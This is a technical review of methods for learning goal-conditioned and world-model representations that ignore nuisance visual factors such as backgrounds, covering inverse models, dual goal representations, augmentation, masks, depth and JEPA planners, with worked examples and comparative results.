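*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) proposes AC-State, which encodes two observations k steps apart and trains a classifier to predict the first action taken between them. Among all encoders that allow the best possible prediction, AC-State seeks the one with the fewest distinct latents.

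In a simple example, a robot arm moves a puck among four positions in a row, in front of a screen that turns light or dark at random. At each step the arm pushes the puck left or right, if there is room, or leaves it alone. If the puck moves from position 2 to position 3, the arm pushed it right, whatever the screen showed. An encoder with eight latents, one for each combination of position and screen, predicts the arm's action no better than an encoder with four, one for each position, so the encoder need not represent the screen. A model that predicts future images would have to represent the screen, and if the screen showed a film, the model could use much of its capacity to represent the film.

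One step is not enough, though, because positions 1 and 4 could share a latent without harming any one-step prediction. The puck can reach that latent from 2 only by a push to the left, and from 3 only by a push to the right. Over two steps, a puck that gets from 2 to 4 must have gone right first, while one that gets from 2 to 1 first went left or stayed where it was. The classifier can distinguish these cases only if the encoder gives 1 and 4 different latents.

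Lamb and colleagues report latents nearly identical to the true states for a robot arm with changing light and background, a maze shared with other agents, and a simulated house. Many of their experiments needed only a few thousand interactions. The method suits an agent with many goals because one encoder represents everything the arm can control and nobody has to choose a reward.

The method also requires that the agent's actions during data collection not depend on the exogenous part. If the arm usually pushed right when the screen was dark, the screen would help to predict the first action between distant observations, and the encoder would keep it. Recordings from a policy that already reacts to the table can therefore make the method fail. The encoder also discards an object that the arm could move but never touches, because in the data it behaves just like the background. An inverse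 model discards a goal marker painted on the table as well, since the arm can't control it. This does no harm if the goal is given as a photograph of the puck in the desired position, which the same encoder can process.

### Where action prediction fails, and a repair

The original argument assumed that k need not exceed D, the most steps that the shortest route between any two endogenous states can take. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) shows that this is wrong. In one of its examples, the agent's choice matters in only one of four states, where one action starts a three-step loop and the other a two-step loop. D is 3, but the model needs to distinguish two of the states only when k is at least 4, so a model trained with k up to 3 can merge them.

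If some number of steps is enough, 2D² + D steps are always enough. Levine and colleagues also construct cases that need about D²/2 steps, so the bound can't be made much smaller in general. With D = 10, the safe limit is 210 steps. Such a long limit makes learning harder, because most first actions have little effect after 210 steps and the classifier has to learn from the few that still do.

No number of steps is enough in periodic environments. Suppose the puck starts in the centre of a machine and the arm pushes it left or right. A belt then carries the puck to a tray and back to the centre, whatever the arm does. The cycle takes three steps, and only the action at the centre matters.

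An inverse model has to separate left from right, because the action can be inferred from which of the two the puck reaches after one step, but it does not have to separate left from the tray. Starting from the centre, the puck can be at the left after 1, 4 or 7 steps and in the tray after 2, 5 or 8, so the step count, which the classifier is given, already distinguishes them. When the puck starts in either place, the arm's action has no effect, so later positions give no information about it. Since the method favours fewer latents, it merges the tray with one of the other positions. If that position is the left, the agent cannot tell whether the puck will be in the tray or back at the centre after the next step, and a plan based on these latents can fail.

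ACDF fixes this by adding a forward model, which has to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. This stops the encoder from merging states when doing so would make the future ambiguous. In the machine, the merged latent sometimes leads to the tray and sometimes to the centre, so the forward model makes errors until the encoder separates the two states. The inverse model is still needed to stop the encoder from giving every observation the same latent, which the forward model could predict perfectly.

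Levine and colleagues prove that, if k is large enough, an encoder that minimises both losses represents the endogenous state correctly, and that the smallest such encoder has no superfluous latents. The proof assumes unlimited data, finitely many states and deterministic effects of actions. It covers only the exogenous states that occur in the process the agent learns from. A fourth table that never appears in that process is a new value of e, so the theorem does not constrain a neural network's output for it.

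### Goals described by travel time

The dual goal representation of Park and colleagues is a function that gives the temporal distance d*(s,g) from each state s to the goal g. In a deterministic environment, this distance is the number of steps on the shortest route. For four positions in a row, with one push per step, the function is a list of four numbers, one distance for each position.

| Goal | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
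|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Position 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Position 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Photographs of the puck at position 3 have the same list, (2, 1, 0, 1), whether the table is pale or dark. The agent can also use the list to choose an action. From position 1, pushing right leads to an entry of 1, while staying leaves the entry at 2, so pushing is better.

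The sufficiency theorem generalizes this rule to picking the action with the highest expected value of γ^d, where d is the distance from the next state to the goal. This policy is optimal because γ^d is the optimal value of a state at distance d. Two goal observations of the same underlying state have identical dual representations (the noise-invariance theorem). This is because the reward depends only on whether the current state and the goal state are the same, so replacing one goal observation with another of the same state leaves the rewards unchanged, and therefore the optimal values and distances too.

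The exact lists are available only in small problems. Park and colleagues computed them for Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours, and represented each state and goal by its distances from 64 random boards. Agents given these distances learned faster and reached more goals than agents given the original boards. Each board still had its own representation, so the benefit came from organising the information by travel time, not from invariance.

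For larger problems, they use recorded data to train a value function V(s,g) = ψ(s)ᵀφ(g), the inner product of a state vector and a goal vector, and then use φ(g) as the policy's goal input. Unlike the plain distance between two vectors, the inner product can represent journeys that are longer in one direction than in the other. Across 13 tasks, the inner product averaged 42% success and the distance 38%.

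On the 13 OGBench tasks with coordinates as input, the learned representation averaged 41% success, compared with 34% for the raw goal and 35% for the best alternative representation. With two other learning algorithms, the averages were 39% versus 33% and 23% versus 20%. Results were mixed on the seven tasks with images as input.

| Image task | Raw goal image | Dual representation |
|---|---|---|
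| Ant maze, medium | 66 | 78 |
| Ant maze, large | 26 | 40 |
| One cube | 53 | 58 |
| Two cubes | 9 | 9 |
| Everyday scene | 25 | 26 |
| Button puzzle, 3 by 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Button puzzle, 4 by 4 | 65 | 0 |

The dual representation was best or tied for best on five of the seven tasks, but it scored zero on both puzzles. Its unweighted average over all seven is 30%, below the 38% for raw goal images. It probably failed on the puzzles because a separate goal encoder prevents the network from comparing the current and goal images from its first layer onwards. When Park and colleagues imposed the same separation on the raw-image agent, it also scored zero on both puzzles. This drawback applies to any method that compresses the goal image on its own, and it is unrelated to backgrounds, which never change in OGBench.

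### Exact distances and learned embeddings

The invariance theorem applies to exact distances, which depend on a reward for reaching the goal state even when the current image differs from the goal image. The practical method instead counts a goal as reached only when the current observation and the goal are the same stored observation. This can train the representation to separate different images of the same state, which is the opposite of invariance.

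Suppose a dataset contains recordings from a pale table and a dark table, and no recording moves from one to the other. Park and colleagues draw 30% of the goals for training the value function at random from the whole dataset. With equal numbers of recordings from each table, about half of these goals show the other table, so they appear unreachable in the data. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step, the value is −100 for an unreachable goal and about −9.6 for a goal ten steps away. The correct solution for this training signal therefore gives the two photographs of position 3 very different vectors. A background that changes during each recording would weaken the effect, because the recordings would connect different backgrounds.

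Park and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the goals at test time in three environments, and the learned dual representation lost less performance than the raw goals. This is useful evidence of robustness, but noise added independently to each number is a much simpler disturbance than a new table, which changes large parts of an image together and can look like the puck. For a surface that was absent from training, φ(g) is just the output of a neural network on unfamiliar input. The method also transforms only the goal. The policy still receives the raw current observation, so even a perfect goal representation would not help if the new table appeared in that observation.

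### Hidden factors behind the state and the goal

The methods so far try to remove the background from the latent. *DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with a hidden factor that changes both the state and the goal. In the paper's example, an agent learns to lift a cube and then has to lift a sphere. The object's shape affects both the agent's current observation and the appearance of its goal, so training can link the two in a way that fails when the shape changes.

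Statisticians call such a factor a confounder, and the standard remedy is backdoor adjustment. Suppose two laboratories supply equal amounts of data. Laboratory A has mostly pale tables and goals on the left, and laboratory B has mostly dark tables and goals on the right. Among pale tables, 90% come from A. The arm pushes left 90% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B, whatever the table. Overall, it pushes left on 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82% of pale tables, which makes the colour look important. Adjustment weights the laboratories by their share of all data instead of their share of pale tables. This gives 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 50% for either colour, which removes the false link between colour and direction.

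This calculation requires knowing the laboratory, but the confounder in DSAP is hidden. Wang, Zhao and colleagues use a learned causal graph as a substitute. The graph records which parts of the current state influence each part of the next state, and whether the action does too. They fit it to recorded transitions with a penalty on the number of links. A network then combines the state with the graph to produce an abstracted state, in which variables without causal links, such as a block that nothing can move, lose their influence. The policy receives the abstracted state, the graph and the goal. Both steps average over several sampled graphs to approximate the adjustment.

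The causal argument is less convincing than the engineering. In the causal diagram, the harmful path runs from the state through the hidden factor to the goal and then to the action. But a goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as input, and conditioning on the goal blocks that path under the usual rules of causal inference. The practical difficulty is missing data. If the recordings include no pale table with a goal on the right, they do not show what to do in that case, and reweighting them cannot add that information.

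Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested DSAP on simulated manipulation tasks with altered conditions. The object to lift changed from a cube to a sphere, the table to wipe had more friction, and the blocks to stack had new shapes and colours and sat next to an immovable one. The success rates over ten seeds, in per cent, were as follows.

| Method | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAP | 94.6 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
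| Best other method | 90.1 | 81.6 | 86.9 |
| DBC | 61.2 | 51.7 | 42.8 |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4 | 75.6 | 81.3 |
| DSAP without state abstraction | 69.6 | 71.8 | 58.3 |

The leading methods' results varied by roughly 7 to 11 points between seeds, so the lead is clear for wiping but uncertain for lifting and stacking. On three further tasks, DSAP led in picking and matching, and the rival method CDL was slightly ahead in reaching (94.8% against 92.8%). In the last two rows, using a wrong graph lowered results by 9 to 21 points, so the graph's content matters and not just the extra network. Removing the abstraction lowered results by 25 to 32 points.

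These tests do not isolate appearance. More friction changes the dynamics, and a sphere needs a different grip from a cube, so neither friction nor shape is a nuisance factor. DSAP also requires a factored state, which is a list of separate variables such as each block's position and colour. Wang, Zhao and colleagues name this requirement as the main limitation and suggest using vision-language models to divide images into objects. For the puck task, that step would have to find the puck on an unfamiliar table, which is the same problem an invariant encoder has to solve.

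## Varied training images and goals stated without appearance

A developer can also get invariance without deriving a new test for when two observations show the same state. Recolouring a stored image of the puck doesn't change the puck's position, so the original and the copy are matched observations that take almost no effort to produce. Another option is to give the agent a goal or an observation that contains less information about appearance, such as a mask marking the target's location.

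### Random changes to the training images

Image augmentation applies a random change to each stored image before the agent learns from it. A random shift moves the whole picture by a few pixels. A random convolution passes it through a small filter with random weights, which alters colours and textures but not the layout. A random overlay blends the camera image x with an unrelated photograph y:

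x̃ = (1 − α)·x + α·y

*Dream to Generalize* draws y from a collection of 1.8 million scenes. With α = 0.5, a puck that differs from the table by 40 grey levels differs by 20 after blending, so the agent has to find a fainter puck in a busier picture.

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two uses of such images. The agent can simply train on originals and altered copies together, or an extra loss can penalise it for treating them differently. Applied to the encoder Φ, the extra loss is the average of

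‖Φ(x) − Φ(τ(x))‖²

over stored images x and random changes τ. This loss constrains the encoder only along the changes in the collection. Suppose three numbers describe an image: the puck's position p, the table's brightness b and the strength of the wood grain g. If τ changes only b, an encoder that outputs p + g has a consistency loss of zero. It even outputs the correct position if all the training tables are smooth, with g = 0. On a table with g = 1, it places every puck one position too far to the right. *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same objection in general terms: whoever designs the augmentations needs to know in advance how the test images will vary.

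Some recent results seem to contradict this. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained world-model agents on clean scenes, without goal inputs. They applied a small shift to half of each batch, and a shift and an overlay to the other half. One loss pulled together the latents of the two versions of a frame, and another trained the world model to predict the same future from either version. Under seven kinds of unseen distraction, the mean return on four manipulation tasks was 132, compared with 40 for the underlying agent. Much of this gain came from the two losses. On two of the tasks, removing them but keeping the altered images cut the return to a third.

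Park, Myung and colleagues conclude that consistency drives the robustness, whatever the augmentation, but their appendix supports a weaker claim. When they replaced the overlay with random convolution, the agent still performed well with new colours but much worse against video backgrounds. New camera angles remained difficult even with the overlay.

An augmentation can also destroy something the task needs. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for moving right, a rule that no longer holds once the image is rotated. In the platform game of Cherepanov and colleagues, covering random patches with colour improved the agent on seven of the eight hardest visual changes, although large gaps remained. An agent trained with random cropping and resizing never learned the game, probably because cropping disturbs the screen positions it uses to judge cliffs and time its jumps.

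When the goal is given as an image, random shifts should be the same for the camera image and the goal image. If each is shifted separately by up to four pixels, a four-pixel-wide puck that is already at its goal can appear eight pixels away from it, or twice the puck's width. Overlays are better chosen separately for each image, which is an easy way to produce mismatched backgrounds for training. Colour changes should be separate only if the goal does not depend on colour.

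The benefit can be large on a physical robot. In *Augmentron* (2026), policies trained on a fixed set of real data succeeded in 18.0% of 150 trials with distractors. Replacing half of that data with augmented data raised this to 45.3%. Success in familiar conditions also rose, from 66.7% to 76.7%, so distractors still lowered the better policies' success rate by about 31 percentage points.

### Photographs of a scene that does not move

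Recolouring an image cannot change the camera's viewpoint. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025) therefore collect images of static scenes while varying the camera, lighting and clutter. All images of one scene show the same state, so they match without the replay that PA-SF needs. A simulator can also produce these images without accurate physics, because it only has to render the scene.

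The policy learns by imitation, not by reinforcement. It copies 200 demonstrations per task that people recorded by steering the robot. Meanwhile, two contrastive tasks train its encoder. State similarity means recognising one state under different viewing conditions. Relative observation disentanglement means working out whether two images differ because the state changed or only because the viewing conditions did. If d is the distance between the outputs for two images, the losses are

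d² for the same state, and max(0, 0.5 − d²) for different states

The loss discourages collapse because, with a constant encoder, every pair of different states adds 0.5 to the loss. Shrinking all the latents does not help either, because the margin is fixed at 0.5. Half of each batch comes from a single task, since the encoder could otherwise lower the loss by separating tasks instead of states.

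One further loss trains the encoder to predict the outlines of important objects, and a second trains it to predict how the camera moved between two images. The second is incompatible with strict invariance, because an encoder that gave the same output from every viewpoint could not predict the camera's movement. Yang and colleagues can combine this loss with the aim of invariance because they measure d after a small extra network, which can discard the viewpoint while the encoder keeps it. Adding both losses raised success by about 29 percentage points on average, so good results here do not require an encoder that ignores the camera.

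Tests on two real arms included putting a pen in a cup and opening a toy tap. Across new viewpoints, lighting and distractors, average success was about 40% higher than with plain imitation and over 18% higher than with demonstrations augmented by image-generating models. Those models could produce views from about 30 degrees away but not from more extreme angles. When the matched images came from DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings, success from new viewpoints reached 60% in the pen task and 70% in a book task, compared with 20 to 30% for ordinary training on the same recordings. Each real-world score comes from 20 trials, so a success rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36 to 81%.

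Variety became expensive at the margin. Going from 100 static scenes to 10,000 raised success from new viewpoints from 27% to 43%.

### Marking the target with a mask

A goal photograph shows the target's surroundings even when they don't matter. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the photograph with a mask, an image that is white where the target is and black everywhere else. A detector redraws the mask at every step and adds it to the camera image as a fourth channel, alongside red, green and blue.

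Simulated robot arms with a camera near the hand learned by reinforcement to reach any of 15 household objects. They came within 10 centimetres of the target in 99.9% of trials, both for those objects and for five new ones. Agents that received the target's exact coordinates succeeded in about 99% of trials, while agents that received a close-up picture of the target learned poorly. The masks in these trials could be made from the simulator's record of the target's position. The results therefore show that a policy can follow a good mask to both familiar and new objects, but not that a good mask is available on every background.

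The mask can also supply the reward. If it covers a share m of the image, the reward is

2/(1 + e^(−10m)) − 1

which is 0.05 when the target fills 1% of the image and 0.46 when it fills 10%. This works because the camera travels with the hand, so the target looks larger as the hand approaches. A fixed camera above the puck would give no such signal.

Shahriar and colleagues trained a policy in simulation with exact masks marking the goal object, then ran it on a real arm with masks from Grounding DINO, a pre-trained detector that finds objects from a text description. The arm came within 15 centimetres of familiar objects in 96% of 25 trials, and the rate was 92% for each of two sets of new objects. The masks removed appearance from the goal, but the policy also received the ordinary camera image. It transferred to the real arm only because training had augmented each simulated image by blending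 in 20% of a random real photograph.

In the second experiment, another arm learned from scratch in the real world, and the detector supplied both the goal and the reward. With Detic as the detector, the arm learned to reach its targets in 60,000 steps. With Grounding DINO, it failed, because the detector often marked things other than the target and the agent pursued the reward from these false masks. A false detection may make a trained policy fail one attempt, but during training it can teach the agent to seek the wrong thing.

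A mask specifies where something is and little else. It cannot specify that a cup's handle should be on the left, and a box around a cup does not indicate where to grip it. Colour can still be part of the goal if the detector searches for "the red block", but the detector then has to distinguish red from blue under the new lighting. If the goal is to push a puck to a chosen spot, the spot is an empty patch of table with nothing to detect, so the builder would have to draw the mask from coordinates.

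### Goals as combinations of codes

An earlier approach keeps the goal image but describes it more coarsely. *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL* (Islam, Zang and colleagues, 2022) splits an image's latent into segments and replaces each segment with the nearest vector in a learned list. Ten vectors and four segments give 10,000 possible combinations, so a new goal can be a new combination of familiar vectors. The reward is the share of segments in which the current and goal images have the same vector.

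Rounding to the nearest code removes small disturbances and magnifies larger ones. If two neighbouring codes are 0 and 1, a new table that moves a segment from 0.30 to 0.40 leaves the code at 0, but one that moves it from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the code to 1. The method also does not identify colour as irrelevant. In a demonstration with coloured digits, one segment tended to encode the shape and the other the colour. If one of four segments encodes the table, a goal photograph from another table limits the reward to 0.75 even when the puck is exactly in place.

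Islam and colleagues found that their agents reached new goals in small mazes in fewer steps than agents with continuous latents. In a simulated puck-pushing task with images, using 8 or 16 segments sped up learning, but the agent failed with only 4. They also proved that coarser goals remove one source of error on goals not used in training, though this advantage disappears as the number of training goals grows. The proof covers goals from a single distribution, and the experiments kept appearance fixed, so neither is evidence about unseen environments.

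### Depth and navigability

Paint and lighting change a table's colour but not its distance from the camera. *DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact in a reinforcement learning agent without goal inputs. A small network takes only the depth image and gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the colour image by these weights, so pixels with weight 0 turn black. Training changes the colours at random but not the depth, so the recolouring doesn't affect the pixel weights.

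Across three levels of visual change in four simulated manipulation tasks, the agent kept an average of 82.5% of its training return, compared with 55.9% for the next best method. Results varied widely between tasks. At the hardest level, the return for lifting a cube fell from 444 to 227, while the return for a two-armed insertion task fell only from 381 to 372. Pham and colleagues show that the masks for a real arm resemble the simulated ones, but they give no success rate.

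Depth is used only to select pixels, which keep their colours. The agent can therefore distinguish a red cube from a blue one, but a new colour on the cube can still confuse it. A target painted on the table is at the same depth as the table, and a very thin puck can disappear in the sensor's noise. Using depth also replaces one set of augmentations with another, because training has to imitate the errors in depth measurements. *Now You See That* (2026) lists these errors, including noise that varies with distance, optical distortion and differences in calibration.

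Ai, Wu and Hsu (2023), in *Invariance is Key to Generalization*, removed colour from the policy's input. Their walking robot navigates to a given location using a policy trained in simulated indoor scenes to imitate a path planner. One pre-trained network estimates depth from the colour image, and another labels the objects. A fixed table then converts the labels into navigability, roughly whether the robot can go there. Success averaged 88% across the simulator, a laboratory, a corridor, a pavement and grassland. A policy with raw colour images averaged 26%, and one with depth alone averaged 54%. The scores in the real settings are all multiples of 20%, which suggests only five trials in each.

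Each input supplied information the other lacked. With depth alone, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials on the pavement, because the edge of a path is often level with the grass beside it. With navigability alone, it succeeded in 20% of trials on the grassland, because navigability does not show how far away a tree is. The conversion table also depends on the robot. It counts stairs as free space, which suits a legged robot but would be dangerous for a wheeled one.

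Ai and colleagues attribute the result to a smaller difference between simulated and real inputs. They measure this difference by how well a simple classifier can tell the two apart, from 0 (no better than guessing) to 2 (always right). For the grassland, navigability alone scores 1.40, but navigability combined with depth scores 1.82, about the same as raw colour images at 1.80. The combination still reached the goal in 80% of trials there, compared with 20% for colour images, so what the input contained evidently mattered more than how easily the classifier could tell simulated from real inputs.

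### Choosing by what the builder controls

If the builder can list the likely changes and imitate them in software, augmentation takes the least work. It can be applied to old recordings as well as new ones, and it needs no resets. Changes of viewpoint are harder to imitate, but a builder with access to the scene can keep it still and photograph it from many sides. Neither approach requires control over the robot's dynamics.

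Masks and depth are suitable inputs when the builder can say in advance what determines the right action. A mask is enough if the task is to reach a named object, and depth may be enough if the right action depends on the shape of the surroundings. A person can also check these inputs by eye. Before training any policy, the builder can photograph the puck on twenty unfamiliar tables and count how often the detector finds it. A learned latent has no visibly correct value, so an error on a new table is much harder to notice.

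Learned invariance is worth that difficulty when the goal is an arrangement that is hard to mark or name, or when the relevant changes are too varied to reproduce in training images. Developers who control the environment can then train on matched observations of the same state. If they have only recordings, they must rely on rewards, actions or travel times between states.

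## Planning towards a goal image with a learned world model

A world model can also learn from recordings without rewards, and an agent with a world model doesn't need a policy network. It encodes the camera image and the goal photograph, predicts in latent space where many sequences of actions would lead, and carries out the one predicted to end nearest the goal. The agent is goal-conditioned because its actions depend on the goal image, but it learns no policy from reward. Maes and colleagues explain in describing their test platform that reinforcement learning optimises a policy over many trajectories, while this kind of planner solves a short optimisation problem each time it acts. Findings about planners therefore may not apply to trained policies.

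### One planning step

The world model consists of an encoder and a predictor of the next latent. The planner in Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, looks for the actions that minimise

‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where ẑ_H is the latent predicted at the end of the sequence and z_g is the latent of the goal image. It searches with the cross-entropy method, which would run as follows on the puck task.

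1. Encode the camera image and the goal photograph.
2. Draw 300 candidate sequences from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each has five blocks of five actions, or 25 small movements.
3. For each candidate, apply the predictor once per block, feeding each predicted latent back in as the next input.
4. Keep the 30 candidates whose final latents lie closest to z_g.
5. Set the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the best 30, and return to step 2. Maes and colleagues use 30 rounds for Push-T, the block-pushing task, and 10 for their other tasks.
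6. Carry out the resulting sequence, take a new camera image and start again.

Suppose the latent is the puck's position, the puck starts at 0, the goal is at 4, and each block moves the puck by the number drawn. The first 300 candidates end around 0, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The best 30 end between about 2.8 and 5.2, with an average of 3.6, so the second round samples around that average.

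*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) finds that planning fails when the goal lies beyond the planner's imagined sequence, even if the real simulator replaces the learned predictor. Making the predictor up to 81 times larger did not extend the planner's range. The usual tests of LeWorldModel avoid this problem because the goal image shows a state 25 steps later in the same recording, which is as far as the planner looks ahead. These tests also never pair a scene with a goal image that has a different background.

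Such a mismatch may harm planning less than it harms a learned reward, because the search uses only the order of the candidates. If the predictor does not change the numbers that encode the surface, a photograph of another table adds the same fixed penalty described earlier to every candidate, so the plan does not change. A new surface can still do harm if it distorts the puck's encoded position or gives the predictor a latent unlike any it was trained on.

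### How LeWorldModel prevents collapse

LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design in which the model learns to predict the latent of the next image instead of its pixels. The prediction loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual next latent. A constant encoder makes this loss zero, so every JEPA needs some protection against collapse. DINO-WM, the planner discussed earlier, gets it by freezing a pre-trained image encoder. LeWorldModel trains its encoder from scratch and minimises

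prediction loss + 0.1 · SIGReg

SIGReg is a penalty on the distribution of the latents. It projects a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a standard normal distribution. A constant encoder maps every input to the same latent, so the penalty is large. If the values are standard normal along every direction, the latents as a whole must be normally distributed, with equal spread in all directions.

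The resulting model has 15 million parameters, trains on one GPU in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Its mean success rate over four tasks is 86%, compared with 85% for DINO-WM. The tasks are walking between two rooms (Two-Room), positioning a two-jointed arm (Reacher), Push-T, and moving a cube with a robot arm (OGBench-Cube).

SIGReg controls how the latents are distributed, but not what they encode. A still background is easy to predict because it is the same in the next frame, so an encoder can use it to fill the distribution without increasing prediction error. If all the recordings show the same background, training does not constrain how the encoder responds to a different one.

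Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, tested this weakness in DINO-WM by changing the background of a simple maze only at test time. Over 50 pairs of start and goal, DINO-WM succeeded 80% of the time on the familiar background and 48% on a strong colour gradient. Across four new backgrounds and a set of moving dots, it lost an average of 21.5% of its original success rate. They then trained a small encoder on top of the frozen features with a reward-free version of bisimulation, which makes the distance between two latents match γ times the distance between their predicted successors. This agent succeeded 78% of the time on the familiar background and on average lost nothing when the background changed. Randomising backgrounds in 40% of DINO-WM's training data cut its average loss to 7.8%, but it still lost 22% on the strong gradient, which the randomisation had not covered.

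The bisimulation condition alone can't explain this success. Without rewards, its only exact solution sets every distance to zero, because the largest distance could be no more than γ times itself. An additional loss term has to keep the latents apart, and Toso and colleagues apply it only along directions that the background does not dominate. Their method for finding those directions relies on a regularity they observed in three pre-trained encoders. With an encoder trained from scratch, the average loss was 29.4%.

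LeWorldModel also trains from scratch, and it seems more fragile than DINO-WM. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) reports that in Push-T, DINO-WM's success fell only moderately when the objects' appearance changed, while LeWorldModel's collapsed. A new background colour was hard for every model tested and hurt LeWorldModel most.

### Flow-JEPA and the predictor's share of the blame

Huo, Song and Luo (2026), in *Flow-JEPA*, suggest that the predictor is partly responsible for such failures. LeWorldModel predicts one block at a time, so an early error enters every later prediction. Flow-JEPA predicts all five future latents together. It starts from random latents Z₀ and moves them in eight small steps towards a likely future, given the current latent and the planned actions. In training, the predictor receives points on the line between random latents and the recorded future Z,

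Z_τ = (1 − τ)·Z₀ + τ·Z, with τ between 0 and 1

and learns the direction Z − Z₀. It therefore practises on many inputs that are not latents of any recorded image.

The test adds noise to a patch of background away from the agent and the objects. The noise has a standard deviation of 100 on the 0–255 brightness scale at the centre of the patch, which falls with distance d from the centre as exp(−d²/2r²). The radius r is 35 pixels, except in Push-T, where it is 10. The table gives success rates in per cent. Each comes from 50 rollouts, except for LeWorldModel's clean scores, which Huo and colleagues took from its original paper.

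| Environment | LeWorldModel, clean | LeWorldModel, noisy | Flow-JEPA, clean | Flow-JEPA, noisy | Origin of Flow-JEPA's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87 | 76 | 100 | 96 | Trained with its predictor |
| Reacher | 86 | 74 | 90 | 90 | Copied from a one-step model, then trained further |
| Push-T | 96 | 58 | 96 | 90 | Copied from a one-step model and frozen |
| OGBench-Cube | 74 | 58 | 82 | 66 | Trained with its predictor |
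| Mean | 86 | 67 | 92 | 86 | |

The 19-point gap under noise has a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 27 points, accounting only for sampling error. Flow-JEPA's advantage is therefore real for these trained models, but it is uneven, since both models lost 16 points on OGBench-Cube.

Huo and colleagues argue that a well-structured representation does not guarantee robust dynamics. Suppose a clean image of a state has the latent z and a noisy image of the same state has z + δ. SIGReg shapes the distribution of latents over all images, and the prediction loss trains LeWorldModel's predictor only on the latents of recorded images. Neither forces the predictor to predict the same future from z + δ as from z.

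This argument is correct. If a predictor multiplies an error by 1.5 at every step, five steps turn δ into 7.6δ, while a predictor that halves the error leaves 0.03δ. The same encoder could therefore be adequate with one predictor and useless with the other. But the argument applies only to encoders that lack invariance, since δ would be zero under perfect alignment.

It's less clear that the predictor explains the scores. Huo and colleagues did not measure δ for either model, so Flow-JEPA's encoder may have shifted less. This is a serious possibility in Two-Room and OGBench-Cube, where each model trained its own encoder. Push-T is better evidence for their view. Flow-JEPA's encoder there was copied from a model with a one-step predictor and kept frozen, yet the agent lost only 6 points, compared with LeWorldModel's 38. But Huo and colleagues do not say whether the encoder was copied from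 the LeWorldModel they tested.

The proposed mechanism also does not fully match the test. Flow-JEPA's training adds noise to the future latents, but a noisy camera image shifts the current latent, which is always clean in training. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of training on noise from that of predicting the whole sequence at once.

Push-T had the smallest patch of noise because a radius of 35 pixels reduced LeWorldModel to 8%. Flow-JEPA also scored 8% at that radius. If those scores replaced the ones in the table, the means under noise would be 54% and 65%, and the gap would shrink from 19 points to 11. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, prove that robustness must have a limit. If altered images of two different states can have the same latent, and some action leads to different results in those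 states, no predictor can be right about both. They conclude from this theorem and from tests on four families of world models that a robust encoder matters most. However, they study deliberately chosen alterations, which are harsher than random noise.

Huo and colleagues also do not specify whether they added noise to the goal image. The planner's cost function uses the goal latent directly, without passing it through the predictor, so improving the predictor could not correct an error in that latent. If the goal image stayed clean, the experiment tested only how well the agents perceived the current scene.

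The encoder can also make a large difference when the predictor's design is fixed. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) froze several video encoders, trained the same small predictor on each, and planned with the cross-entropy method. On a manipulation task that none of the predictors had trained on, agents with V-JEPA encoders succeeded about nine tenths as often as they did on familiar tasks. An agent with VideoPrism completed 5 of 40 episodes, and one with VideoMAEv2 completed none. This experiment tested transfer to a new task rather than a new background. A comparable test for Flow-JEPA would run both predictors on one frozen encoder and measure δ first.

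### Splitting the latent by what the agent controls

Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, change what the encoder learns. They split LeWorldModel's latent of 192 numbers into a controllable part of 128 and an uncontrollable part of 64. One predictor forecasts the controllable part from its current value and the action, and another forecasts the uncontrollable part without the action. A one-step inverse loss makes the action recoverable from two successive controllable parts, though it has the blind spots described earlier. An adversarial loss makes the action hard to recover from the uncontrollable parts, and SIGReg keeps the whole latent spread out. The planner uses only the controllable part of both the scene's latent and the goal's.

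The distractors in the main test were two coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image at constant speed without covering the task. Byrd and colleagues compared CF-JEPA with LeWorldModel and with the Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM), which applies an inverse loss to the whole latent and does not use SIGReg. Their success rates, in per cent, were as follows:

| Task | LeWorldModel, clean | LeWorldModel, distractors | SMWM, clean | SMWM, distractors | CF-JEPA, clean | CF-JEPA, distractors |
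|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86 | 7 | 66 | 10 | 61 | 48 |
| Push-T | 96 | 1 | 83 | 86 | 78 | 87 |
| OGBench-Cube | 74 | 42 | 84 | 84 | 81 | 85 |
| Two-Room | 87 | 33 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 95 |

LeWorldModel failed even though it had trained with the same kind of rectangles. A rectangle moving at constant speed is easy to predict whatever the agent does, and its position varies from image to image. An encoder can therefore satisfy both of LeWorldModel's losses by tracking rectangles and ignoring the arm. On Reacher, a network trained to reconstruct images from LeWorldModel's latents could not reproduce the arm, but one given CF-JEPA's controllable part could.

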